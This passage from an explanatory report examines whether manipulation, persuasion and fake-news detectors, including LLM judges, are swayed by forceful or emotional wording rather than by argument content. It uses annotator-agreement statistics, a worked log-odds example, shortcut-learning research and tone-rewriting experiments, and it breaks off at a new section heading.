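Here A is how often two annotators agree, and C is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. MentalManip's kappa was 0.596, which researchers usually call moderate. About 70% of its dialogues received the final label "manipulative". Two annotators who each said yes at random 70% of the time would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of dialogues, so a kappa of 0.596 corresponds to agreement on about 83%.

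All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues, and one version of the dataset contains only these. Its labels are more consistent, but it leaves out the 1,085 dialogues on which the annotators disagreed.

High agreement would not prove that the labels are right, because kappa would be 1 even if every annotator mistook anger for manipulation. Some of the annotators' comments suggest that they did respond to surface cues. During long sessions, MentalManip's annotators became oversensitive to cues and patterns and began to see manipulation more readily. The five students who labelled Khanna and colleagues' dialogues, with a kappa of 0.429, found manipulation that involved anger or shaming fairly easy to label, but found denial and feigned innocence hard. Labels in such data are likely to be most reliable where the wording makes the manipulation obvious.

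Annotators may also call a message manipulative because they dislike its conclusion. Evidence on how much tone and disagreement each contribute comes mostly from neighbouring fields. Health researchers study reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to restrict their freedom. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns, cites research in which people found "you must" and "you have to" more threatening to their freedom than "you could" or "consider". One of the four items on a standard questionnaire for this sense of threat is "The message tried to manipulate me", as *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* shows. A link between commanding language and perceived manipulation is therefore plausible, but we can't tell from a total score how people answered that one item.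 Earlier organ donation research also used some wording, such as "Stop the denial!", that was far harsher than a real campaign would use.

For a master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people a fictitious campaign about saving energy and asked directly about manipulation. People were more likely to find the campaign manipulative if they thought that it bypassed reason or that its makers were indifferent to giving them reasons. Perceived trickery and covertness did not predict this. These results suggest that people judge the argument and not the tone, but that is hard to reconcile with Dekker's finding that people did not find the campaign more manipulative when its reasons were removed. The sample was small and highly educated, and the measure of bypassing reason had only two questions.

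The evidence on disagreement is mixed. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* lists agreement with prior beliefs and emotional appeal among the shortcuts people use to decide which arguments to trust. But in *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann found in two experiments with 1,040 participants that sharing a politician's party only weakly affected whether people called a false or misleading statement a lie. Lying is a narrower category than manipulation, and its clearer standard may leave less room for bias.

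Dataset builders could measure the effect of tone separately from the effect of disagreement. *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, independently varied how commanding a notification sounded and whether the new temperature suited the user. A similar test for annotators would show mild and forceful versions of the same political message to both its supporters and its opponents. Tone would be affecting the labels if both groups called the forceful version manipulative more often than the mild one, and disagreement would be affecting them if opponents called both versions manipulative more often than supporters did.

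### Which boiler messages are missing

The four boiler messages from the first section would fare differently in the two kinds of data.

| Message | Data with technique labels | Filtered dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forceful warning (honest) | Probably labelled as an appeal to fear | Included if it sets off a filter, and annotators can then label it honest |
| 2. Flat warning (honest) | Included, mostly without a label | Scarce |
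| 3. Forceful sales pitch (manipulative) | Included and labelled | Included and labelled |
| 4. Flat sales pitch (manipulative) | Included, but without a label | Scarce |

Data labeled by technique lacks forceful warnings that are marked as honest, so a classifier trained on it has no examples showing that fear can be justified. Filtered dialogues are better in this respect, because the filters' false alarms supply honest messages that sound manipulative.

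Both contain few correctly labelled examples of the flat sales pitch, because it has no familiar phrase for a filter to match and no emotive word for an annotator to mark. MentalManip contains some calm manipulation, such as a dialogue in which one character tells a frightened character that there is nothing in the world to worry about, but that character's fear gives the reader a reason for suspicion. Collecting labelled examples of the flat sales pitch would require someone who knows what the seller left out.

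## Why does a model rely on wording when the argument itself is there to read?

A model may rely on wording because wording predicts the training labels better than the model's reading of the argument does. A small calculation shows that this reliance can occur even if the model weighs both kinds of evidence perfectly.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a training set contains 500 manipulative messages and 500 others, and forceful language appears in 80% of the manipulative messages and 20% of the others. This association can come from the labels, the choice of texts or the annotators. The model can also classify messages by content, meaning whether the claims have support and whether something relevant is missing, but this is right only 70% of the time. Suppose also that the two signals are independent given the label, so that within each class, classifying by content is as accurate for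 forceful messages as for flat ones.

The best way to combine such signals is to add their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and positive above it. Each signal contributes ln(a / b), where a is the share of manipulative messages that contain the signal and b is the share of other messages that do.

- Forceful wording adds ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386.
- Content that looks manipulative adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847.

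Flat wording and content that looks sound subtract the same amounts. The sum starts at 0 because the two classes are the same size, and the logistic function σ converts the final sum into a probability.

| Wording | Content looks | Manipulative messages | Other messages | Log-odds | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful | manipulative | 280 | 30 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Forceful | sound | 120 | 70 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
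| Flat | manipulative | 70 | 120 | −0.54 | 0.37 |
| Flat | sound | 30 | 280 | −2.23 | 0.10 |

The counts give the same probabilities without logarithms. Of the 190 forceful messages whose content looks sound, 120 are manipulative, which is 63%.

A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the forceful boiler warning from the first section, even if the model evaluates its content correctly. The warning's log-odds are 1.386 − 0.847 = 0.539, which is a probability of 0.63. The flat sales pitch gets 0.37 and passes, even if the model correctly detects that something is missing. The flat warning gets 0.10.

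In this example, the content judgement changes the scores but never a verdict. It would decide verdicts only if its accuracy exceeded 80%, because its log-odds would then outweigh the 1.386 from tone. Until then, no rule based on the two signals is more accurate than following tone, which is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for following content.

If real classifiers add up evidence in this way, the honest texts they flag should be more forceful than the honest texts they pass. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports such a difference for a propaganda detector run on articles that Llama 3.1 had written as non-propaganda. The 80 articles that the detector wrongly flagged averaged 2.6 rhetorical techniques, and the rest averaged 2.2. The gap is small, so other features probably mattered too.

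### When the association no longer holds

A rule that is optimal for a classifier's training data can do harm when the classifier is used on data that differs from the training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Safety warnings are a likely case, because honest writers make them forceful too. Suppose 90% of honest warnings and 90% of manipulative ones are forceful. Tone then doesn't help distinguish them, and a forceful warning whose content looks sound should score 0.30, but the classifier still gives it 0.63. It flags 90% of the honest warnings, up from 20% of the honest messages in training. Its accuracy on a balanced set of warnings is 50%, compared with 70% for judging by content alone.

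The proportion of manipulative messages can also change. If only one message in ten is manipulative, the sum should start at ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197 instead of 0. With this correction, a forceful message whose content looks sound scores 0.16 and passes, and the classifier flags only forceful messages whose content also looks manipulative. This lowers the false-positive rate from 20% to 6% on ordinary messages and from 90% to 27% on safety warnings, but all calm manipulation still passes.

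*Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested misinformation detectors under a deliberate distribution shift. A language model rewrote news items and social media posts in a positive or negative tone while keeping their claims. In training, tone matched the label, for example with false items negative and true ones positive. In the test, the researchers reversed the pairing. DeBERTa, a compact text model trained for the task, averaged 80.2% accuracy over 16 datasets under ordinary conditions and 19.2% after the reversal. BERT fell from 78.1% to 9.1%. Scores so far below 50% mean that the detectors were following tone. Training on these data also improved DeBERTa's accuracy on separate sentiment classification tests by up to 26.7%.

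The pairing in that experiment was much stricter than 80/20, so its result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. When the researchers also sorted existing texts by tone, without rewriting them, the effect varied widely. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on a collection of rumours but only from 96.1% to 90.2% on posts about vaccines. Perhaps other features of the vaccine posts predicted the labels well enough to outweigh tone, as content does in the calculation once it is more than 80% accurate.

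### Facts that the text does not contain

A content accuracy of 70% may be optimistic because the text often lacks the deciding facts, as with the boiler messages. Wan and colleagues built two datasets of short factual statements in which a true sentence and its false counterpart differ only in the answer. For example, one true sentence says that people were last on the Moon in December 1972, but a wrong date would read just as well. The trained detectors scored only slightly above 50% on these datasets.

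When the content judgement is only 50% accurate, it contributes log-odds of 0, so the score depends only on tone. Every forceful message scores 0.80 and every flat one scores 0.20. The forceful boiler warning is close to this case because a classifier without access to the alarm cannot check the reading.

### Why models learn tone first

Training lowers the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693. In the worked example, using tone alone lowers the average loss to 0.500, and adding content lowers it only to 0.447, so a model that has learned tone has already made most of the possible improvement. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a similar effect in language modelling, where the loss drops as soon as a model recognises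 a familiar phrase or stylistic cue, even if it has not learned anything deeper.

Researchers call the tendency to learn simple features before complex ones simplicity bias. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for it in a simplified network. If α is the share of training examples in which the surface feature matches the label, the network learns that feature first when

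surface strength × (2α − 1) > core strength.

The core feature is the one that makes the label correct. With α = 0.8, the factor in brackets is 0.6, so the model learns tone first if tone is more than about 1.7 times as strong as content. Fazla and Hashemi leave open how to measure strength, so the condition is hard to apply to a real dataset. When the condition holds, the expected loss early in training on examples that break the pattern, such as honest forceful messages, is above 0.693, which is worse than guessing.

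This would matter little if later training corrected it fully. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They then define shortcut bias as

bias = (network's reliance on the shortcut) − (best classifier's reliance on it).

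The subtraction is needed because some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal, as in the calculation above. In tests on synthetic data, one feature was right 85% of the time and another was right 90% of the time. When the less accurate feature's signal was 64 times as large, networks relied on it too heavily, at the expense of the more accurate one. Adding layers increased this bias, while linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of it.

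These experiments used synthetic data and images, so applying them to tone is an inference, though a plausible one. A model can recognise an emotion word in isolation, and such words often recur throughout a message, whereas finding an unsupported claim requires comparing several sentences.

A model may rely on wording even when the content always indicates the correct label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. One feature always gave the correct label, while a second, the shortcut, matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. It had relied on the shortcut for most training examples and used random noise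 in the inputs to memorise the exceptions. A manipulation classifier might likewise memorise the few honest forceful messages in its training set without learning to recognise new ones.

Puli and colleagues trace this result to the margin, roughly the distance between the training examples and the boundary where the verdict changes. Standard training favours solutions with a large margin, and a large-scale shortcut makes one easier to achieve. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks can still learn shortcuts when training limits the margin, so this cannot be the only cause. The two studies of linear models also seem to conflict, since the linear models Hermann and colleagues tested were nearly unbiased. The likely reason is that their inputs contained no extra noise that the models could use to memorise exceptions.

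### What a prompted judge brings from pretraining

An LLM judge needs no labelled training set, so it doesn't have to learn an 80/20 association from one. This protected the two prompted models that Wan and colleagues tested. When the association between tone and label was reversed, Mistral's average accuracy fell only from 53.9% to 51.9%, and Llama 3's from 58.8% to 52.6%. However, both models had little accuracy to lose, and both are now old.

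A prompted judge can still associate forceful wording with manipulation because of pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned from vast amounts of text. A developer can count how many manipulative texts in a labelled dataset are forceful, but has no such count for the pretraining text.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six language models to rate 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable, without defining either term. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that professional raters considered unreliable, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also rated 32% and 35% of the reliable sites as unreliable. The ratings were nearly as good when the models saw only a site's web address. GPT-4o mini's F1 was 0.77 with the address alone and 0.79 with the homepage. Much of the apparent assessment of the text must therefore have come from what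 the models already associated with the outlet.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, lists the keywords that three models produced to explain their ratings. "Neutral tone" and "neutral language" were among the most frequent for reliable sites, and "sensational language" was among the most frequent for unreliable ones. These keywords are weak evidence of what caused a rating, since a model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

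A similar association seems to appear in a very different task. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had language models play jurors in criminal cases and varied how emotional the defendant's statement was. Emotional appeals could hurt the defendant, and Wu suggests that the simulated jurors took them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. Wu notes that many of the results resemble findings about human juries, so the models may have learned the association from human writing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes sentiment bias in its benchmark for LLM judges, defined as emotional tone rather than correctness changing the verdict.

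Pretraining can leave a model with a stronger bias against hedges than against confident wording. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), LLM judges compared a correct answer with an incorrect one. Adding certainty markers to the incorrect answer made Llama 3 8B choose the correct one 7.1% more often, and adding hedges made it do so 17.1% more often. That judge was rating answer quality, and one looking for manipulation may treat hedges differently, so developers cannot assume that a bias found in one task carries over to another.

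### If the two signals are not independent

The calculation assumed that tone does not affect the content judgement, but a model might rate the same claim as less well supported when the wording is emotional.

Suppose the content judgement is right for 75% of messages with the tone typical of their class (forceful manipulative messages and flat honest ones) and for only 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, but a forceful message whose content looks sound now scores 0.67 instead of 0.63. For honest forceful messages, the content judgement is no better than chance.

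Average accuracy can then be misleading. If those two figures were 95% and 45%, the content judgement would be right 85% of the time overall, which is above the 80% mark. But the classifier would still flag 55% of honest forceful messages, because their content would look manipulative too.

Dependence can also help, because forceful manipulation may be easier to detect than calm manipulation. It often contains a blatant mismatch, as the forceful boiler pitch does. If the content judgement were right for 85% of forceful messages, whether honest or manipulative, an honest one that looked sound would score 0.41 and pass. The model's accuracy on flat messages would not affect the result for forceful ones.

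The problem is harder when the label depends on whether the tone fits the facts, as it does in several philosophical accounts of manipulation. Suppose four kinds of message are equally common. Alarming messages about serious dangers and calm messages about trivial ones are honest, while alarming messages about trivial dangers and calm messages about serious ones are manipulative. Half of the alarming messages are manipulative, and so are half of the messages about serious dangers, so each signal alone has log-odds of 0. Adding the two log-odds still gives 0, although tone and seriousness together determine the label. A nonlinear network can learn this combination, but Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks favoured features with a simple linear relation to the label, even when a more complex feature predicted it better. If tone alone predicts the label moderately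 well, as in most of the datasets described so far, a network may rely on tone and not learn the combination.

### If the model reads the argument better

A stronger model should judge content more accurately. At 90% accuracy in the calculation, a forceful message whose content looks sound scores 0.31, while a flat message whose content looks equally sound scores 0.03. Both now pass, but the tenfold difference in scores still matters when a developer uses the score itself as a manipulation penalty.

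Stronger models rely less on some surface features but not others. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to edit surface cues out of texts while keeping the meaning, then checked whether a classifier's prediction changed. It first tested ten cues in a task where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, which has stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used one combination of words such as "always" and "never", even though it was strongly associated with a label in the data. A developer therefore cannot infer that a model relies on a cue from the cue's association with a label in the training data.

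RoBERTa had no such advantage on a dataset of toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as religious minorities correlate with toxicity. RoBERTa's accuracy was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0% on the combination of group and label that each model handled worst. Forceful language and manipulation could be similarly hard to separate, because ordinary human writing contains both the association between them and exceptions to it.

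Size alone did not stop models from relying on wording in an experiment by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They fine-tuned language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to complete facts, and gave each type of fact, such as a place's country, its own grammatical pattern. The largest model was 94% accurate with the familiar pattern and 40% accurate when the same facts appeared in another type's pattern. When key words in the familiar pattern were replaced with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. Every type of fact had only one pattern, so the association was stronger than 80/20, and even the largest model is small compared with today's leading systems.

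*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four much stronger models, which classified 1,421 genuine celebrity stories and 379 genuine hard-news articles as real or fake from the text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 17.5% of the celebrity stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors, at about the same rate in both genres, so a prompted model need not have this bias. Their low false-positive rates don't prove that they read the articles better, though, because a model that labeled every article real would have a false-positive rate of zero.

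The celebrity stories were more emotional and vivid than the hard news, but tone was probably not the main cause of the difference. When Lai had 50 of them rewritten in a hard-news style, GPT-5.2 labelled 32% of them fake, up from 22%, and DeepSeek's rate did not change. Lai also examined the explanations that the two models generated for 85 false positives. In total, 35 treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify and 27 expressed distrust of entertainment journalism, including six that did both. When a model can't verify a claim, its verdict depends largely on its prior assumptions about that kind of text rather than on its judgement of the content. Reading the text more accurately doesn't supply the missing facts, so a stronger model may still rely on tone, topic or genre when it judges a claim like the one about the alarm.

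## What happens to a detector's verdict when only the wording changes?

The direct way to test whether a detector relies on tone is to give it a text and a rewrite that changes only the style. If the verdicts differ, the wording must be responsible.

No published experiment appears to have tested a manipulation classifier by changing a text's tone while keeping its content the same. Jiang and colleagues tested paraphrases of customer-service replies, but a paraphrase is not meant to change the tone. Wang and colleagues did not rewrite any dialogues to test whether profanity caused GPT-4's errors. The evidence therefore comes from the related tasks of detecting persuasion, detecting false news and checking scientific claims.

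### How a rewriting test works

Existing forceful and flat texts also differ in topic, length and quality, so comparing a detector's scores for them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Rewriting the same text in a different style removes most of these differences, and a language model can easily produce thousands of rewrites. However, language models often change more than they are asked to.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem by testing whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they begin with a vowel, which should make no difference. The researchers added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Someone comparing only the two scores would wrongly conclude that beginning with a vowel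 lowers the score by two points.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o changed the review back to begin with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, a difference of zero. For a manipulation classifier m and a forceful message x, the same method gives

effect of forceful wording = m(forceful(flat(x))) − m(flat(x)),

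where "flat" and "forceful" are instructions to a rewriting model. The model's habits, such as correcting spelling, affect both terms and cancel out.

Rewriting a text twice cancels out unintended changes only if they are equally likely in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whatever the tone. If a model invents claims when it makes a text forceful, but not when it makes one flat, the invented claims remain in the comparison. Rewriting twice is therefore no substitute for checking that the claims are unchanged.

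Rewriting a text can lower a detector's accuracy whatever the new tone is. *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media* (2026) reports that RoBERTa's accuracy at detecting clickbait fell from almost 100% on the original texts to 73.7% on clickbait-style rewrites, 63.6% on neutral ones and 46.8% on formal ones. BERT's accuracy fell in the same order but much less, to 85.3% on formal rewrites. A good test therefore needs a control, such as a paraphrase that keeps the original tone.

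### Toning persuasion down and up

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, included such a control. They began with human-written texts that annotators had labelled persuasive: online news, posts by diplomats and government bodies, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models each produced four new versions of every text:

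- a paraphrase with the same level of persuasion;
- a subtle version, with persuasion that is "harder to detect";
- an intensified version, with stronger persuasion;
- an open-ended version, which the model wrote freely from a one-sentence neutral summary.

The resulting dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 texts in six languages. The same four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) then acted as detectors, answering yes or no when asked whether a passage contained persuasion.

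The researchers measured performance by F1. Each English test set had 500 persuasive texts and 500 others. If a detector flags t of the persuasive texts and f of the others,

F1 = 2t / (t + f + 500).

On the English texts, subtle rewriting lowered F1 by 20.4% on average. Intensified rewriting raised it by 5.3%, and open-ended writing by 9.8%. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.7%, so rewriting alone cannot explain the effect of the subtle versions. In the other five languages, subtle rewriting lowered F1 by 9% to 43%, depending on the language and the detector.

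Modzelewski and colleagues did not rewrite the 500 non-persuasive texts, so the number that a given detector wrongly flags, f, is fixed for each dataset. F1 therefore varies only with how many persuasive texts the detector flags. Both counts can be calculated from the published scores. For GPT-4.1 Mini on English news, f is 115, and the results below are averaged over the four rewriting models.

| Version of the persuasive texts | F1 | Share flagged |
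|---|---|---|
| Human-written original | 0.74 | 72% |
| Paraphrased | 0.70 | 66% |
| Subtle | 0.40 | 31% |
| Intensified | 0.81 | 85% |
| Open-ended | 0.90 | 99.9% |

Toning the texts down more than halved the number this detector caught. But the experiment cannot show whether a detector would wrongly flag an ordinary text made more forceful, the kind of error that affects the boiler warning.

Detectors also varied widely around the 20% average. Subtle rewriting lowered Gemini's F1 on the ChangeMyView posts by only 6%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the scores imply that Gemini flagged about 95% of even the non-persuasive posts, which left little room for tone to change its verdicts.

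The share of texts flagged also depended on which model rewrote them. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 35% of the subtle news texts that Gemini wrote and 26% of those by Gemma. Among the intensified texts, it flagged 76% of its own and 93% of Gemma's. A study that used only one rewriting model could have reported a figure at either end of these ranges.

The implications of these results for manipulation are less clear. Modzelewski and colleagues define persuasive text as text that uses language in a specific way to influence readers. Their categories include loaded or exaggerated wording, but also "justification", or giving reasons for a claim. A persuasion detector should therefore respond partly to tone, and a rewrite that removes all the loaded words may no longer be persuasive in this sense. Two annotators checked 400 of the generated English texts and agreed that 88.2% were persuasive, kept the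 facts and followed the instructions. Most of the failures were small factual changes.

The detectors' instructions probably enlarged the effect. They told each model to be very conservative and to answer no unless it was fully sure, so a slight loss of confidence could turn a yes into a no. The rewrites also changed several features at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of emotion from that of certainty. The subtle versions used "might" and plain declarative sentences more often, while the intensified ones had more comparatives and superlatives, such as "best" and "worst".

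### Making true news sound emotional

Research on false news fills one of these gaps because it includes rewrites of honest texts. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite news stories in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, whether each story was real or fake. The rates below come from their published counts for 1,584 celebrity stories, half of them true.

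| Version | True stories labelled fake | False stories labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% |
| Positive | 51% | 55% |
| Negative | 54% | 64% |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% |

Tone affected the verdict more than truth did. Among the original stories, a false one was 14 percentage points more likely than a true one to be labelled fake. Rewriting a true story from neutral to negative raised its chance of being labelled fake by 34 points. Positive emotion had almost as large an effect as negative emotion, so negativity alone does not explain the result.

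The false-positive rate more than doubled on the negative versions, but overall accuracy fell only from 57% on the originals to 55%, because the model also labelled more of the false stories correctly. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the rise in false positives.

Some of the rewrites changed facts. An expert compared ten stories of each tone with their originals and found changes in none of the neutral versions but in three of the negative ones, mostly because the model had altered quotations. A true story altered this way may no longer be true, and labelling it fake would then be fair. If 30% of the negative celebrity stories had changed and the detector had labelled all of those fake, it would still have labelled 35% of the unchanged ones fake, well above the original 20%. But the sample was tiny and came from political news, so the true share of altered stories could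 be much higher.

Another check by Tahmasebi and colleagues suggests that tone is the cause. They neutralised the positive and negative versions of 90 political stories, and the detector's F1 on the results was within two points of its F1 on stories they had neutralised directly. This second rewrite removed the emotion but would probably have left altered quotations in place.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three collections of news that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in four tones. Sensational and emotionally charged versions cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value. Objective and neutral versions did little harm, and slightly raised accuracy on the celebrity stories.

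The models also remained confident when they were wrong. Singh and colleagues measured the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and the share of those answers that are right. A model that is 95% confident but right only half the time has a gap of 0.45. Sober rewrites changed the gap by −0.03 to +0.10, while sensational and emotional ones increased it by 0.22 to 0.40. A moderation system that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of these errors.

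To see how this happens, Singh and colleagues read each model's provisional answer after every layer of the network. On the original articles, the models' confidence rose too high and then came down in the last few layers. On the emotional rewrites, it mostly did not come down.

Several weaknesses limit what the result shows about tone. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may resemble one another more than those by human writers do. The prompt asked for a tone but did not tell it to keep the facts. Singh and colleagues also do not report errors separately for true and false stories. Labelling every emotional article fake would have made the models right about half the time, but other patterns of error could produce the same accuracy. The models might also do worse at any task on these rewrites. Singh and colleagues suggest asking them to identify the topic of the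 same articles, which would show whether the drop in performance is specific to judging truth.

The two studies found different effects of neutral wording. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the political stories fell from 74% to 62% when Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote them in neutral language, mainly because the model classified more false stories as real. The neutral rewrites used by Singh and colleagues caused no comparable drop in similar models' performance. Different rewriting models and instructions may explain this, but neither study tested that possibility.

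### Separating emotion from other kinds of style

"Sensational" covers many things, including emotion words, short sentences, dramatic openings and appeals for attention. *MANTIS* (2026) separates three of them by using GPT-5 Mini to change either the writing style (mainstream newspaper or tabloid), the strength of emotion, or the framing (public information or a bid for attention and shares). Two annotators checked 60 rewrites and found that 58 kept the factual claims.

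In the main test, true stories received the tabloid, emotional or attention-seeking version and false stories received the sober one. All seven prompted models became less accurate under each change. On 90 political stories, the accuracy of the newest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell from 81% to 66% when the style changed, to 63% when the emotion changed and to 62% when the framing changed. On celebrity stories, its accuracy started at only 60% and fell by at most 2.5 points.

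The three changes often caused errors on different stories. Of the celebrity stories that Llama 3.1 8B had originally judged correctly, it misjudged 41 only after the change of style, 42 only after the change of emotion and 82 only after the change of framing. A detector that passes a test with emotional rewrites may therefore still fail when a message asks readers to share it.

The pattern does not depend entirely on GPT-5 Mini. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to rewrite a set of Chinese news stories, all four models they tested again lost accuracy under every change. However, the researchers always made true stories livelier and false stories calmer, and the published averages do not show how much of the loss came from each. The averages measure how far tone can mislead a detector, but not the false-positive rate for forceful honest writing.

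The effect of emotion also depends on how researchers change it. In *MANTIS*, the emotional change left the accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa at 90% on political stories. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa detector on stories from the same collection, but gave the true stories a negative tone and the false ones a positive tone. The detector's F1, averaged over the true and false classes, fell from 0.81 to 0.60. The instructions in *MANTIS* were stricter about keeping quotations, sources and degrees of certainty, which may explain part of the difference. The direction of the changes may also explain part of it, since false stories became neutral in *MANTIS* and positive in the other study.

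### Making true stories sound sober

Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 celebrity stories as hard news. The sober wording did not make GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2 itself more likely overall to label the stories real, even if emotional wording makes true stories look false. GPT-5.2 changed its label from fake to real for two stories and from real to fake for seven. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed three labels in each direction.

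These numbers are too small to show that sober wording makes matters worse. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. The verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran DeepSeek on 249 true stories it had labelled fake, with the same prompt and the setting for random variation at zero, 94 received a different label. So a few changed verdicts among 50 stories could have nothing to do with the rewrite. Testing each version several times would help separate the effect of the rewrite from this instability.

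The rewrites also lost content. Their average length fell from 231 words to 139, and only about half of the named people, places and organisations remained. The main facts survived in nine of the ten rewrites Lai checked, but a story with fewer names and details gives a reader less to verify. That loss may have cancelled any benefit from the calmer tone. Lai therefore treats the experiment as evidence that style is not the whole explanation, but not as proof that style has no effect.

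The larger experiment by Tahmasebi and colleagues, which used stories from the same collection, supports Lai's result. After neutral rewriting, Llama 3.1 stopped labelling 78 true celebrity stories as fake but began labelling 81 others as fake, so its false-positive rate stayed at 20%. Adding emotion made true stories look much more suspicious to this model, but removing it did not reduce false positives overall.

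Reber and colleagues warn that adding a feature and removing it can have effects of different sizes, so measuring one effect does not establish the other. The effects may differ here because the original stories were only mildly emotional, while the model-written versions were extreme. A detector might then classify ordinary lively prose without bias but still flag an urgent, frightening warning. Persuaficial fits this explanation, since annotators had chosen its texts for their persuasive language, and toning them down had a large effect.

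### Certainty, urgency and imagery

Researchers have tested emotion far more thoroughly than the other three kinds of forceful language. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of certainty in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*. They gave 11 openly available models claims from scientific papers, each with a table or figure, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. They then had a language model rewrite each claim in several ways, such as to sound more cautious or more convincing to reviewers. In another test, it added a single word, such as "approximately" or "noteworthy".

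Most models' accuracy did not change significantly, but their answers shifted. Cautious wording made every model more likely to say that the evidence supported a claim, by 2 to 6 percentage points when it did and by 2 to 9 points when it did not. Adding one cautious word had a smaller effect in the same direction. The versions meant to convince reviewers made models less likely to accept correct claims, by up to 6.5 points, though the change was significant for only six of the 11 models.

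Part of this shift may be justified, because "approximately 46.6% of participants" is a weaker claim than "46.6% of participants" and needs less evidence. Four researchers checked 282 of the rewrites and judged that 82% had kept the meaning, but they often disagreed about which ones had not. Certainty is hard to test on its own because a hedge also changes how much the writer is claiming.

The direction of the effect also depends on the task. Hedges made a claim easier to accept here, but the LLM judges of answer quality in the previous section scored hedged answers lower. Neither result is enough to predict how a manipulation classifier would respond to "clearly" or "it seems".

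Rewording changed the verdicts of Wu and colleagues' models much less than those of most of the false-news detectors. Their models were given the evidence, while the false-news detectors were given only the article, so access to the facts may reduce a model's reliance on tone. But adding "approximately" is also a much milder change than making an article sensational, and no experiment has compared the same rewrites with and without evidence.

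No published experiment appears to have changed only the urgency or only the concrete imagery of a text and measured a detector's response. *MANTIS* instructed its rewriting model not to invent urgency, so the attention-seeking versions could invite readers to share a story but could not press them with a false deadline.

Urgency and vivid imagery are difficult to change without changing the content. Adding "now" to a message can imply a deadline that the original did not mention, and adding a family asleep in their beds introduces new people. In a fair test of urgency, both versions would state the same deadline and differ only in how urgently they are worded. For imagery, both would describe the same people and the same harm, one in general terms and the other in detail. Even then, the detailed version would contain more information, and a detector might respond to that rather than to the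 vividness.

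## How often are sound arguments flagged as manipulation?

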